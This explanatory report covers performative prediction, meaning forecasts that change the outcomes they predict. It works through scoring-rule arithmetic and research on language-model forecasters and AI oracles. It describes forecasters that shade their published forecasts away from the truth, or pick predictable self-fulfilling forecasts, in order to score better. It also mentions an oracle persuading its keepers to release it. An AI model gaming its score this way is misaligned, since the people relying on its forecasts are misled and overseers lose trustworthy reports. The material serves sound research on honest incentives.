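# Testing language model forecasters when the forecast changes the outcome

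## What it means for a forecast to change its own outcome

A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it is about. Forecasts about people are often performative, while weather forecasts mostly are not, because announcing rain does not affect whether it rains. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. He concluded that economic forecasting was not possible with theory and statistics alone. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence such as "I promise", which performs an act rather than describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting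 Performative Prediction*).

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now make forecasts too, and some of these reach people or programs that act on them. Morgenstern's problem therefore applies to these models, as do some questions about how they behave. Does a model report the outcome it expects once its forecast is released? If several forecasts would each come true, does something other than accuracy lead it to favor one? Does it distort its forecast to get a better score? Do the answers change as models grow larger and more capable?

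### A newspaper, a bank and three accurate forecasts

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. A high forecast probability frightens some of them into withdrawing, which makes the run more likely.

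The rule that links forecast to event is the response function, f. If the newspaper prints the probability p, the run then has probability f(p). In this example

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The chance of a run follows the published forecast closely but not exactly. It is 24.6 per cent if the newspaper prints 30 per cent, and 82.1 per cent if it prints 80 per cent. The two are equal only at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Each of these is a fixed point, a forecast p that is accurate after publication, so that f(p) = p. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point.

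A fixed point is also called a self-fulfilling forecast, a term that can mislead in two ways. First, a self-fulfilling forecast need not bring the event about. When the published forecast of failure is 10 per cent, the bank survives nine times out of ten. Second, some people use the term more loosely. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a reference page on a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish, applies it to any prophecy that makes its event more likely, so a forecast can be self-fulfilling in that sense and still be wrong. The stricter sense, f(p) = p, is the useful one for experiments because an experimenter can check it with arithmetic.

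The response function does not include the unpublished probability, which is the chance of a run if the newspaper prints no forecast. Suppose it is 30 per cent. The formula gives a lower value for f(0), 8.1 per cent, because printing "0 per cent" reassures readers, while printing nothing does not. Grunberg and Modigliani, two economists who took up Morgenstern's problem in the 1950s, made the same distinction between private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome, and public ones, which can.

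The question "how likely is a run?" therefore has a separate answer for each thing the newspaper might do. A conditional forecast states the condition: the chance of a run is 30 per cent if the newspaper prints nothing, and 60 per cent if it prints 60. A forecaster who gives enough of these has described how it believes the published number affects the chance of a run. A reader can then compare the number the forecaster chose to publish with the consequences it expected.

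In the bank's case, higher forecasts raise the outcome, which is positive feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give another example, a video site that displays a clip prominently because it predicts a visitor will like it, which leads the visitor to click on it. Their example of negative feedback, in which higher forecasts lower the outcome, is a traffic service. If it predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to that route and fill it up.

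### Scores, and what they take for granted

Forecasters usually receive a score once the outcome is known. A common one is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the run happens and 0.09 if it does not.

Now suppose the run has a true probability q, and the forecaster reports p. The loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. On average that comes to

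(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting its true belief. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The Brier loss and the logarithmic score are both proper. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed, is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

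The argument works because q stays put while the forecaster considers different values of p. If publication moves the event, q becomes f(p), and the average loss becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Both terms now depend on the report. A forecaster can lower its loss by being accurate or by pushing the event towards near-certainty, where an accurate forecast has a lower expected loss. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models expert forecasting with this feature and finds that strictly proper rules do not deter the expert from manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the report with the best expected score is in general not a fixed point.

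### In what sense a fixed point is honest

Oesterheld and colleagues take the fixed point as their standard of honesty. Their reason is practical. If nothing limits the gap between p and f(p), the real chance of a run could be far above or far below the printed number, and a depositor could conclude nothing from it. At a fixed point the depositor can rely on the number. (They also assume that the system has beliefs for its reports to match, which is a real assumption when the system is a language model.)

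This standard is sound, but it does not cover everything people worry about. King and Mertens (2023) defend people's suspicion of self-fulfilling prophecies in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, while observing that true predictions are hard to fault. In the bank example, the newspaper's forecast is accurate once readers have reacted to it, whether it gives a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of failure. But if the newspaper prints 90 per cent, the bank will probably fail because of the forecast. Since either forecast would be accurate, any objection has to be about how the forecaster came to print one number rather than the other.

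A different worry is that a forecaster may give a report that is not a fixed point but scores better than any fixed point would. A forecaster that does this fails the standard of honesty itself. Both worries are often called "self-fulfilling prophecy", but they require different evidence.

Both appear in the formula for the bank. The losses below come from that formula, with the unpublished probability assumed to be 30 per cent.

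| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the unpublished probability) | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

### Four behaviours that can look alike

A forecaster that ignores its influence gives a forecast of 30 per cent. It may have no information that anyone will read the number, or its designers may have built it to answer as if nobody would. Its forecast would be accurate if nobody saw it, but it is somewhat wrong once people respond to it.

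A forecaster that simply reports a fixed point gives whichever forecast it reaches that will still be right after publication. Oesterheld and colleagues describe how this could happen without any aim of influencing the event. The system treats its picture of the world as fixed while it picks the forecast that fits, then revises the picture to allow for that forecast, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This process can end only at a fixed point, and the starting point can determine which one. In the bank example, starting at 30 per cent leads to 10, and starting at 70 leads to 90. The difference matters a great deal to the bank, but the forecaster has no preference between the two.

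Another forecaster might choose among the fixed points for a reason of its own, such as its score. A forecaster that cares only about Brier loss will avoid 60 per cent, because expected loss is high when an event is close to a coin toss. It will be indifferent between 10 and 90 per cent, where expected loss is the same, even though the bank will probably survive in one case and fail in the other. A forecaster could also choose 10 per cent to spare the depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an ideal system would either not think about influencing the world at all or choose good fixed points over bad ones, and this forecaster is doing the latter. It is still making a decision on the depositors' behalf, and they can't tell that from the published forecast.

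A forecaster that shades its report to score better gives up accuracy when influencing the outcome improves its score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it. With this response function, the score-maximising report, the forecast with the best expected score given its own effect on the outcome, is 100 per cent, even though a run will then follow only 94.6 per cent of the time. This report is slightly inaccurate, but it makes the event more predictable, and its expected loss of 0.054 is lower than that of any honest report.

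An experimenter can seldom tell from one published number which of these has happened. A forecast of 10 per cent fits the second behaviour and both versions of the third, and it would also fit the first if the unpublished probability were 10 per cent. A forecast of 100 per cent might be shading, or it might be ordinary overconfidence from a system that does not consider its readers. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to know the response function and the unpublished probability, and to have some idea of what the forecaster expected each report to lead to.

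### Oracles and the Predict-O-Matic

In AI, concern about forecasts that change their own outcomes began with a safety proposal. Several researchers had suggested that a very capable system would be less dangerous if it could only answer questions, and they called such a system an oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out that an oracle could still affect the world through its answers. Their main fear was that a superintelligent oracle would persuade the people controlling it to release it, but they also saw a milder risk. If an oracle predicts that a stock will rise, investors may bid up the price. They wrote that the worst questions to ask an oracle whose answers people will read are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

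Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs. The low-bandwidth oracle may only choose from a list of answers that its keepers believe to be safe, which is meant to stop it from persuading people to release it. People always read its answer, so its forecast can still change the event. To deal with that influence, the counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, its answer goes to an automatic checker instead of to people, which they call an erasure. The checker waits for the event and then gives the reward. The oracle's best policy is therefore to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual state of the world, because that state no longer affects its reward.

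The design deliberately elicits the unpublished value, so a forecast can be wrong once it is published. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with invented companies whose profits respond to forecasts. After publication, a company earns 70 per cent of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, the oracle correctly predicts 6, investors and customers read the forecast, and the company makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been right after publication (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). A small neural network that they trained on the erased cases learned to predict those almost perfectly, but its error on the published cases never went to zero.

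Whether that error is a defect depends on the purpose of the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks wants people to read its warnings, take precautions, and prevent the disasters it predicts. The oracle should report the unpublished value for that purpose, but an investor who wants to know next year's profit needs the fixed point.

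The other source of the worry is "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story that Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, published on LessWrong in October 2019. It is about a general-purpose prediction machine that learns to make its predictions come true. A machine could learn this without anyone designing it to. Suppose a learning system keeps whatever internal rule has predicted best so far. If a rule happens to issue forecasts that bring themselves about, it will have a good record, and the system will keep it without needing to represent that the forecasts caused the events. Training might go this way, but a story cannot show that it does.

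Whether a language model would account for the influence of its own forecasts is less settled than the parable suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that learns from historical text and then forecasts a share price on which its users will trade. Its training data contains no case where its own forecast changed the outcome, and none where its forecast should have changed the outcome but didn't, so training gave it no reason either to account for its influence or to ignore it. What the model does when its forecasts start to matter therefore depends on how it generalises. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible, though not certain, that a model would search for a self-consistent forecast, and they worry that it would favour whichever futures are easiest to predict. They also do not expect readers to be a reliable check, because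 if shareholders are told that the market will fall, each is better off selling, even if all of them would prefer that it rose.

Settling an argument from generalisation takes experiments, which researchers can run in three kinds of environment. In simulated markets, language models forecast a price that their forecasts help to set. In the purest form, the learning-to-forecast market, participants only forecast, and their average forecast determines the price. In multi-agent games, each model's payoff depends on the other models' moves as well as its own, so a forecast that the players can see may make them more or less likely to produce the outcome it predicts. In advisory loops, people or programs change the event by acting on a forecast. For example, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping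 them do so.

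## Why accuracy scores can reward an inaccurate forecast

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecast cannot affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, cite a 1956 paper in which McCarthy states this condition explicitly. When the forecast can affect the event, a forecaster may get the best expected score by publishing a number it knows to be wrong. We can show why with a linear response function.

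### The arithmetic of a small distortion

Suppose a website forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. The campaign has a 30 per cent chance if the site publishes nothing. Donors like to back a winner, so every 10 points of published forecast add 2.5 points to the chance of success:

f(p) = 0.30 + 0.25p.

Publishing "0 per cent" has the same effect here as publishing nothing, unlike in the bank example. The fixed point is 0.40, the solution to p = 0.30 + 0.25p.

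With this response function, the expected Brier loss, (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), multiplies out to

0.30 − 0.35p + 0.5p².

The loss is lowest at p = 0.35. A forecaster therefore gets the best score by forecasting 35 per cent, even though the campaign will then succeed 38.75 per cent of the time. The table separates the loss into its two terms, the squared gap and the uncertainty of the event.

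| Published forecast | Chance of success afterwards | Squared gap | Uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the unpublished probability) | 37.5% | 0.0056 | 0.2344 | 0.24 |
| 35% (score-maximising report) | 38.75% | 0.0014 | 0.2373 | 0.23875 |
| 40% (fixed point) | 40% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.24 |

A forecast of 40 per cent matches the campaign's resulting chance of success, but it leaves the outcome less certain than lower forecasts do. Publishing 35 per cent instead deters a few donors and makes failure slightly more likely. This lowers the uncertainty part of the score by about 0.0027, while the gap between the forecast and the actual chance adds about 0.0014, so the forecaster gets a better score.

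It does not come out far ahead. The whole saving is 0.00125, or about half of one per cent of the loss at the fixed point. Someone might look for the better forecast by trial and error, printing 35 per cent for some campaigns of this kind and 40 per cent for others. They would need about 80,000 campaigns in each group before the expected difference in average loss reached two standard errors. The forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent have exactly the same expected loss, so the average score cannot separate a forecaster that ignores the donors' reaction from one that allows for it correctly. (That tie comes from the numbers in this example and is not a general rule.)

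The forecaster can lower its expected Brier loss by moving away from the fixed point. Suppose its forecast is lower than 0.40 by a small amount d. The gap between forecast and chance becomes 0.75d, and because the Brier loss squares the gap, this adds 0.5625d² to the expected loss. The event also becomes less uncertain, which reduces the expected loss by 0.05d + 0.0625d². When d is tiny, d² is far smaller than d, so the reduction is larger than the addition. The penalty for the gap rises faster as d grows, and the expected loss is lowest at d = 0.05.

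*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a 2022 post that grew into the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, explains the same incentive through betting. Maximising a proper score is equivalent to trading in a certain kind of market, and a trader who has bought many contracts on an event gains if the event becomes more likely. For example, she might hold 100 contracts that each pay $1 if a candidate wins, when the candidate has a 60 per cent chance. If buying one more at 62 cents would raise that chance to 61 per cent, she would lose a cent on average on the new contract but gain a cent on each of the other hundred. She therefore buys it, at a price that doesn't match her belief about the candidate's chance.

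### How large the distortion can be

Under the Brier loss, any best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function, the amount by which the event's chance rises for each point added to the forecast. For the campaign, the right-hand side is 0.25 × (0.35 − 0.5), or −0.0375, which is the gap between 35 and 38.75 per cent. The formula also gives the direction of the error. With positive feedback, the forecaster exaggerates, printing a number further from 50 per cent than the true chance. With negative feedback it prints a number that is too close to 50 per cent, because a cautious forecast makes the event more certain.

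The gap disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report is exactly 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for smooth proper scoring rules in general, with probability one no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report. Their result assumes that the response function is also smooth and is drawn from a distribution that gives no single value or slope a positive probability.

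An inaccurate forecast can outscore an accurate one even when there is only one fixed point. A strictly proper scoring rule makes the true belief the only best report when the forecaster cannot affect the event. For any such rule and any fixed point short of certainty, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function that has only that fixed point, but under which some other forecast scores better. They start with a case where the event's probability always equals the forecast, so every forecast is accurate, and some more extreme forecast scores better than a moderate one. They then shift the probability very slightly towards the moderate value, which makes the extreme forecast slightly inaccurate, but it still scores better.

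Under the Brier loss, the gap between the forecast that minimizes expected loss and the event's actual probability cannot exceed half the steepest slope of f, because p is never more than 0.5 away from 0.5. For a slope of 0.25, the limit is 12.5 percentage points. The gap reaches this limit when f(p) = 0.125 + 0.25p. The fixed point is then one in six, but the expected loss is 0.125 + 0.5p², which is lowest at a forecast of zero. A forecaster who reports zero is calling the event impossible, yet it happens one time in eight. The expected loss is a tenth lower than at the fixed point, a much bigger reward than in the campaign example, although the forecaster has the same amount of influence.

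The logarithmic score allows smaller errors. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* puts the largest at roughly a fifth of the slope, so forecasts can be off by up to 5 percentage points when the slope is 0.25. The choice of score barely matters for the campaign, where the best report under the logarithmic score is about 35.4 per cent. But Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors under the logarithmic score remain large near 0 and 1 when measured in odds. With a slope of 0.25, a best report of 1 per cent goes with a true chance of about 2.1 per cent, so the event is about twice as likely as forecast.

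As the slope approaches 1, the size of the error becomes a poor guide to how much the forecast has changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a response function that has a single fixed point at 80 per cent and a slope of 0.97 below it. An accurate forecaster publishes 80 per cent and has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. The best-scoring forecast is zero, after which the event has a 2.4 per cent chance and the expected loss is 0.024. This forecast is wrong by only 2.4 percentage points, so it would score well on a test that measured only the accuracy of published forecasts, even though publishing it turned a likely event into a rare one.

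Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how common sizeable errors are, using straight-line response functions and a score equivalent to the Brier loss. With two outcomes, the worst errors matched the theoretical ceiling for slopes up to 0.5. Above that they shrank, because a steep response function brings the event's chance close to whatever the forecaster reports. With five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random response functions and found the best report for 948 of them (the other 52 runs hit a time limit). The distance between the best report and the probabilities it led to averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The best report was further from the fixed point, at 0.152 on average.

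The strength of the forecaster's influence explained only part of the variation in the error (a correlation of about 0.31). The error correlated more strongly, at 0.41, with the fixed point's distance from an even split between the five outcomes. These figures are a poor guide to how wrong real forecasts would be, because raising the forecast for one outcome in the simulated worlds may make an unrelated outcome much more likely, and few real audiences react like that. The simulations also assume that the forecaster knows the response function exactly.

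### Changing the scoring rule

The Brier loss creates an incentive to distort the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for events with two outcomes, a different proper scoring rule can come arbitrarily close to removing that incentive. Whoever chooses the rule must know a limit on how steep the response function can be, but doesn't need to know the function itself.

Every proper rule corresponds to a curve G that bends upwards, where G(p) is the expected score of an accurate forecaster when the event's chance is p. For a best report strictly between 0 and 1, the earlier formula becomes

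p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

G′ is the steepness of the curve, which is how much an accurate forecaster gains when the event becomes more likely. G″ is how sharply the curve bends, and it sets the price of an inaccurate report. The designer therefore wants a curve that bends sharply compared with its steepness at every point. An exponential curve, e^(Kp), does this, because the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. Raising K shrinks the error as far as the designer wants. For the campaign, this rule puts the best report at 0.40 + 1/(3K), so with K = 50 the forecaster prints about 40.7 per cent and the campaign succeeds about 40.2 per cent of the time. (The error is now upwards, because this rule pays more when success is likely.)

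The rule would be very hard to use because its penalties are so uneven. With K = 50, the same misstatement lowers the forecaster's score about 4,000 times as much when the event's chance is two in three as when it is one in two. Oesterheld and colleagues call it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. An AI model trained on such a rule might forecast much worse where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule that keeps errors small has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

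With more than two outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, even for a forecaster with weak influence. In an election with candidates A, B and C, for example, a forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certain victory by each candidate, and G is a surface above the triangle. Contour lines on the surface join forecasts that would earn the same expected score if they were accurate. Suppose that the score improves as A becomes more likely, and that overstating C's chances at B's expense alarms voters into supporting A. The forecaster can then shift its report along a contour line, away from B and toward C, and the true probabilities move uphill toward A. The forecast is wrong about B and C, but its expected score rises because A is more likely to win.

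A scoring rule could prevent this only by penalizing sideways errors heavily compared with the uphill gain, which would require the contour lines to turn sharply everywhere. To prove that they cannot, Oesterheld and colleagues place a circle of fixed size in the middle of the triangle and follow the contour line through the highest point on the circle's edge. That line has to pass around the outside of the circle, so where the two touch, it cannot turn faster than the circle does. They then build a response function that pushes the outcome uphill as the report moves along this gently curving stretch, and show that an inaccurate report there scores better than every nearly accurate one. The exponential rule works with two outcomes because there is no sideways direction.

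The unavoidable error in the paper's construction is about 0.013 times the limit on the slope, when that limit is small. The theorem rules out a perfect rule, but some rules may still have errors too small for most users to care about.

### Drift, reversion and the original probability

Chan had already studied specific response functions, using a different standard of honesty. In Chan's model, an honest expert reports q, the probability of the event before the expert spoke. The user can audit and penalize the expert, and the audit is more likely to catch a report that is far from q.

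Chan calls one response function drift:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q.

The event's chance moves part of the way from q towards the forecast, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction it moves. A forecast of high inflation might work like this if it leads people to buy goods early and so pushes prices up. The other model is reversion, in which a confident forecast makes the event less predictable. Supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win may stay at home, for example. Chan writes this as

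f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)q, with w = 4(p − 0.5)².

The weight w is zero for a forecast of 50 per cent and rises to one for a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. At either extreme, the event has a 50 per cent chance of happening.

Chan proves that under both models, unless q is 0, 0.5 or 1, no strictly proper rule makes q the best report, however large the audit penalty. For drift, the result also requires α to be above zero. As with the campaign, the reason is that the expected audit penalty grows with the square of the misstatement close to q, so a small misstatement adds very little penalty. Chan also gives an exact formula for the best report under drift and the Brier loss. With q at 40 per cent, α at 0.25 and no audits, the best report is 35 per cent. It rises to 37.5 per cent if the expected audit penalty is half the squared misstatement, and approaches 40 per cent as the penalty increases.

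The figure of 35 per cent appears again because the response function is the same: 0.25p + 0.75 × 0.40 is equal to 0.30 + 0.25p. The two cases differ only in the unpublished probability, which is 40 per cent under drift and 30 per cent for the campaign. Under drift, the fixed point is always q (provided α is below 1), because a forecast of q leaves the probability at q. A forecaster that ignores its influence therefore reports q, and so does one that works out how readers will respond and gives an accurate forecast. An experiment that used drift could detect a forecaster that shaded its report to 35 per cent, but if the forecaster reported 40 per cent, the experimenter would not learn whether it had considered its readers.

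These reports differ under reversion. If q is 80 per cent, publishing a forecast of 80 per cent lowers the event's chance to 69.2 per cent, while the fixed point is about 73.4 per cent. The Brier loss is lowest for a forecast of about 68.1 per cent, which leaves the event with a 76 per cent chance. The forecaster understates the chance because a more confident forecast would push it closer to 50 per cent. Chan's numerical results follow the same pattern, with exaggerated reports under drift and understated ones under reversion. They also show that no standard scoring rule keeps reports closest to honest ones in every case, so a user who does not know how an event responds to forecasts has little basis for choosing a rule.

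Chan's solution is to pay the expert a flat fee instead of rewarding accuracy. Only the audit then depends on the report, so the expert does best by reporting q. This moves the difficulty to the audit, which has to detect departures from q, a probability the user does not know. Chan also says it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

### Asking a different question

Boeken and colleagues consider forecasts that are conditional on the decision through which a prediction affects the outcome. In their simplified epidemic example, officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents the surge in cases, which is otherwise certain. No single forecast p can be right, because the resulting chance of many cases, f, is 0 if p is above one half and 1 if it isn't. But a pair of forecasts, many cases without distancing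 and few with it, is right whatever the officials decide.

A proper score still does not guarantee that the forecaster reports such a pair honestly, because the outcome tests only the forecast for the option that officials choose. In a modified version of the example, a surge has a 40 per cent chance with distancing and a 95 per cent chance without it, and officials choose the option with the lower forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, officials order distancing and the expected Brier loss is 0.24. If it reports 99 per cent with distancing and a truthful 95 per cent without, officials do not order distancing. The false forecast is then never tested, and the expected loss on the truthful one is only 0.0475.

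Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for classical scoring rules and propose two alternatives. If the forecast affects the event only through a decision, the payment can depend on how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a suitably scaled proper score added. Alternatively, the payment can use an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produces, which leaves out the uncertainty that the forecaster would otherwise try to reduce. This estimate is simple to calculate for a two-outcome event that can be repeated under the same published forecast. If p is the forecast, f(p) is the probability it produces, and y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes, each coded 1 or 0, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages to (p − f(p))², which is lowest at a fixed point. Elections can be repeated this way only in simulation. Other proposals rely on training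 that ignores the forecast's effect, or score two forecasters against each other.

### From the score to the forecaster

These results all identify the report that a score rewards most. Whether a forecaster gives that report depends on whether it knows how the event will respond to a forecast and whether it is trying to maximise the score. Oesterheld and colleagues assume both. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* adds the condition that the AI must be "inner aligned" to the score, meaning that the goal it acquired in training is the score itself. A trained model may have acquired some other goal, or nothing that could properly be called a goal. Oesterheld and colleagues also note that even if training sets the right incentives on its own examples, the model may optimise a different objective when it makes new predictions. A language model trained on existing text,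 which its forecasts cannot change, could score very well without learning to distort a forecast for a better score.

An observed forecast of 35 per cent for the campaign also would not prove that a model was shading. A model that aims for the fixed point but estimates the slope as one seventh instead of one quarter would give the same forecast, since 0.30 + 0.35/7 = 0.35. Shading would reduce the loss by only half of one per cent, so this mistake is at least as plausible as a deliberate distortion. A conditional forecast could help to distinguish the two. If the experimenter asks how likely the campaign is to succeed once the site has printed 35 per cent, the mistaken model will answer 35 per cent, while a model that shaded its forecast would have to answer 38.75 per cent to be truthful.

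## When several forecasts would each come true

A forecaster will be accurate if it ignores the incentive to skew its reports and publishes only fixed points. But it may have several fixed points to choose from, and they can have very different consequences.

### Why an accurate forecast exists

Morgenstern thought that publishing an economic forecast would necessarily invalidate it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a published forecast could still come true. Simon considered voters who rally to whichever candidate the forecasts favour, and others who rally to the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the argument assumes only that the response function is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

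Simon's argument can be shown on a square graph. The horizontal axis is the published forecast p, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the probability f(p) that it leads to, also from 0 to 1. A dashed diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks where the two are equal. Suppose the curve of f(p) can be drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil. Its left end can't be below the diagonal, which starts at the bottom corner, and its right end can't be above the diagonal, which ends at the top corner. The curve therefore has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p.

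In symbols, f(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1, so if it changes continuously it must equal zero somewhere. (With more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same result.)

Continuity fails when readers act only once a forecast crosses a threshold. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of doctors who intervene when a patient's predicted risk exceeds a fixed level, so that the actual risk jumps at that level. In the earlier epidemic example, where officials act on any forecast above one half, the curve stays at the top of the square until the middle and then drops to the bottom without meeting the diagonal. A large audience may respond more smoothly than a single official, because its members have different thresholds.

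Several fixed points can exist only if the forecast strongly influences the outcome. Once the curve has crossed below the diagonal, it can return only by rising more steeply than the diagonal, so somewhere raising the forecast by one percentage point must raise the event's probability by more than one point. Negative feedback never does this, and neither does weak positive feedback, so a continuous response of either kind has exactly one fixed point.

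### Three accurate forecasts and a better score

Suppose a trade journal forecasts whether a new charging plug will become the standard for electric cars. Manufacturers want to fit whichever plug the others will fit. A forecast below 40 per cent persuades few of them, and above 60 per cent most are already on board, but between those figures many change their minds:

f(p) = 0.15 + 0.25p, up to p = 0.4

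f(p) = 3.15p − 1.01, between 0.4 and 0.6

f(p) = 0.76 + 0.2p, from p = 0.6.

The curve crosses the diagonal three times.

| Published forecast | Chance of success afterwards | Slope of f | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (fixed point) | 20% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| About 47% (fixed point) | About 47% | 3.15 | 0.249 |
| 95% (fixed point) | 95% | 0.2 | 0.0475 |
| 100% (score-maximising report) | 96% | 0.2 | 0.04 |

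Forecasts of 20, 47 and 95 per cent are all accurate, but the expected loss at 20 per cent is more than three times the loss at 95, because a near-certain event is easier to forecast. A forecaster that maximises its score will therefore avoid 20 per cent, and it can do so while still publishing an accurate forecast. If it also misreports its estimate to improve its score, it will publish 100 per cent, which is 4 points too high.

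A learner could quickly discover the advantage of forecasting 95 per cent over 20. About 30 forecasts of each kind are enough for the expected difference in average loss to reach two standard errors, whereas in the crowdfunding example the learner would have needed about 80,000 campaigns in each group to detect the benefit of shading. Detecting the further advantage of 100 per cent over 95 takes about 5,500 forecasts of each kind. If trial and error teaches a forecaster to exploit its influence, it will probably learn to favour predictable fixed points well before it learns to shade, and someone who checks only its accuracy will see nothing wrong.

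### Which fixed point training reaches

A learner may settle on a forecast without comparing scores in this way. Suppose the journal's forecaster starts at 30 per cent and covers many similar contests, of which 22.5 per cent succeed. Its developers retrain it on those results, so it publishes 22.5 per cent next time, and the success rate falls to 20.6 per cent. After a few more rounds, the forecast settles at 20 per cent. If it had started at 50 per cent, it would have risen to 56.5, 77, 91 and 94 per cent before settling at 95.

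The fixed point at 47 per cent separates starting forecasts that move towards 20 per cent from those that move towards 95. It is performatively stable, since a forecaster that publishes exactly 47 per cent will see results that match it. But each round of retraining multiplies any small departure from it by 3.15, so in practice a forecaster will not stay there. Small departures from 20 per cent shrink to a quarter of their size each round, and those from 95 per cent shrink to a fifth. Two forecasters that start at 46 and 48 per cent would therefore end up publishing 20 and 95 per cent, respectively.

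Treutlein and Hudson, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, analyse this kind of learner. With the Brier loss, the rate at which the expected loss changes as the forecast rises is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term comes from the forecast's inaccuracy, and the second from its effect on the event. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating how to adjust a model. Applying one to the outcome distribution removes the second term, so the learner stops adjusting only where p = f(p). At 95 per cent, the second term is −0.18, so a learner that includes it can still reduce its loss by raising the forecast and will go on to 100, while a learner with the stop-gradient stays at 95.

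Developers may get the effect of a stop-gradient without adding one. When they train a forecaster on outcomes in the usual way, they calculate how its loss would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different, keeping the recorded outcome fixed at 1 or 0. Treutlein and Hudson show that the average update is then the same as with an explicit stop-gradient.

Reinforcement learning can behave differently, because a policy-gradient method tries various forecasts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether they scored well by being accurate or by changing the event. It therefore pushes the model towards the forecast that maximises its score. Treutlein and Hudson add that developers could restore the incentive by accident, for example by searching for the training settings with the lowest total loss. For a language model, the training method therefore matters as well as the scoring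 rule. The incentive arises only if the reward depends on events that the model's own forecasts influenced.

Even a learner that accounts for its influence on the outcome may not find the best forecast. If it starts at 30 per cent and takes only small steps that reduce its expected loss, it will stop at 5 per cent, where the loss is 0.149. To reach 100 per cent, it would have to pass through forecasts near 49 per cent, where the loss is highest, or try a distant forecast at random.

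The size of the steps matters under strong negative feedback too. Suppose that near a fixed point of 50 per cent, each extra point of forecast lowers the event's chance by 1.5 points, a slope of −1.5. A forecast of 52 per cent then leads to a chance of 47 per cent. A fully retrained forecaster publishes 47 next, which leads to 54.5, and its forecasts keep moving further from 50. A learner that moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest result goes from 52 to 51.5 and closes in on 50. Treutlein and Hudson prove that full retraining converges to a fixed point from nearby if the slope there is between −1 and 1, while sufficiently small steps need only a slope below 1.

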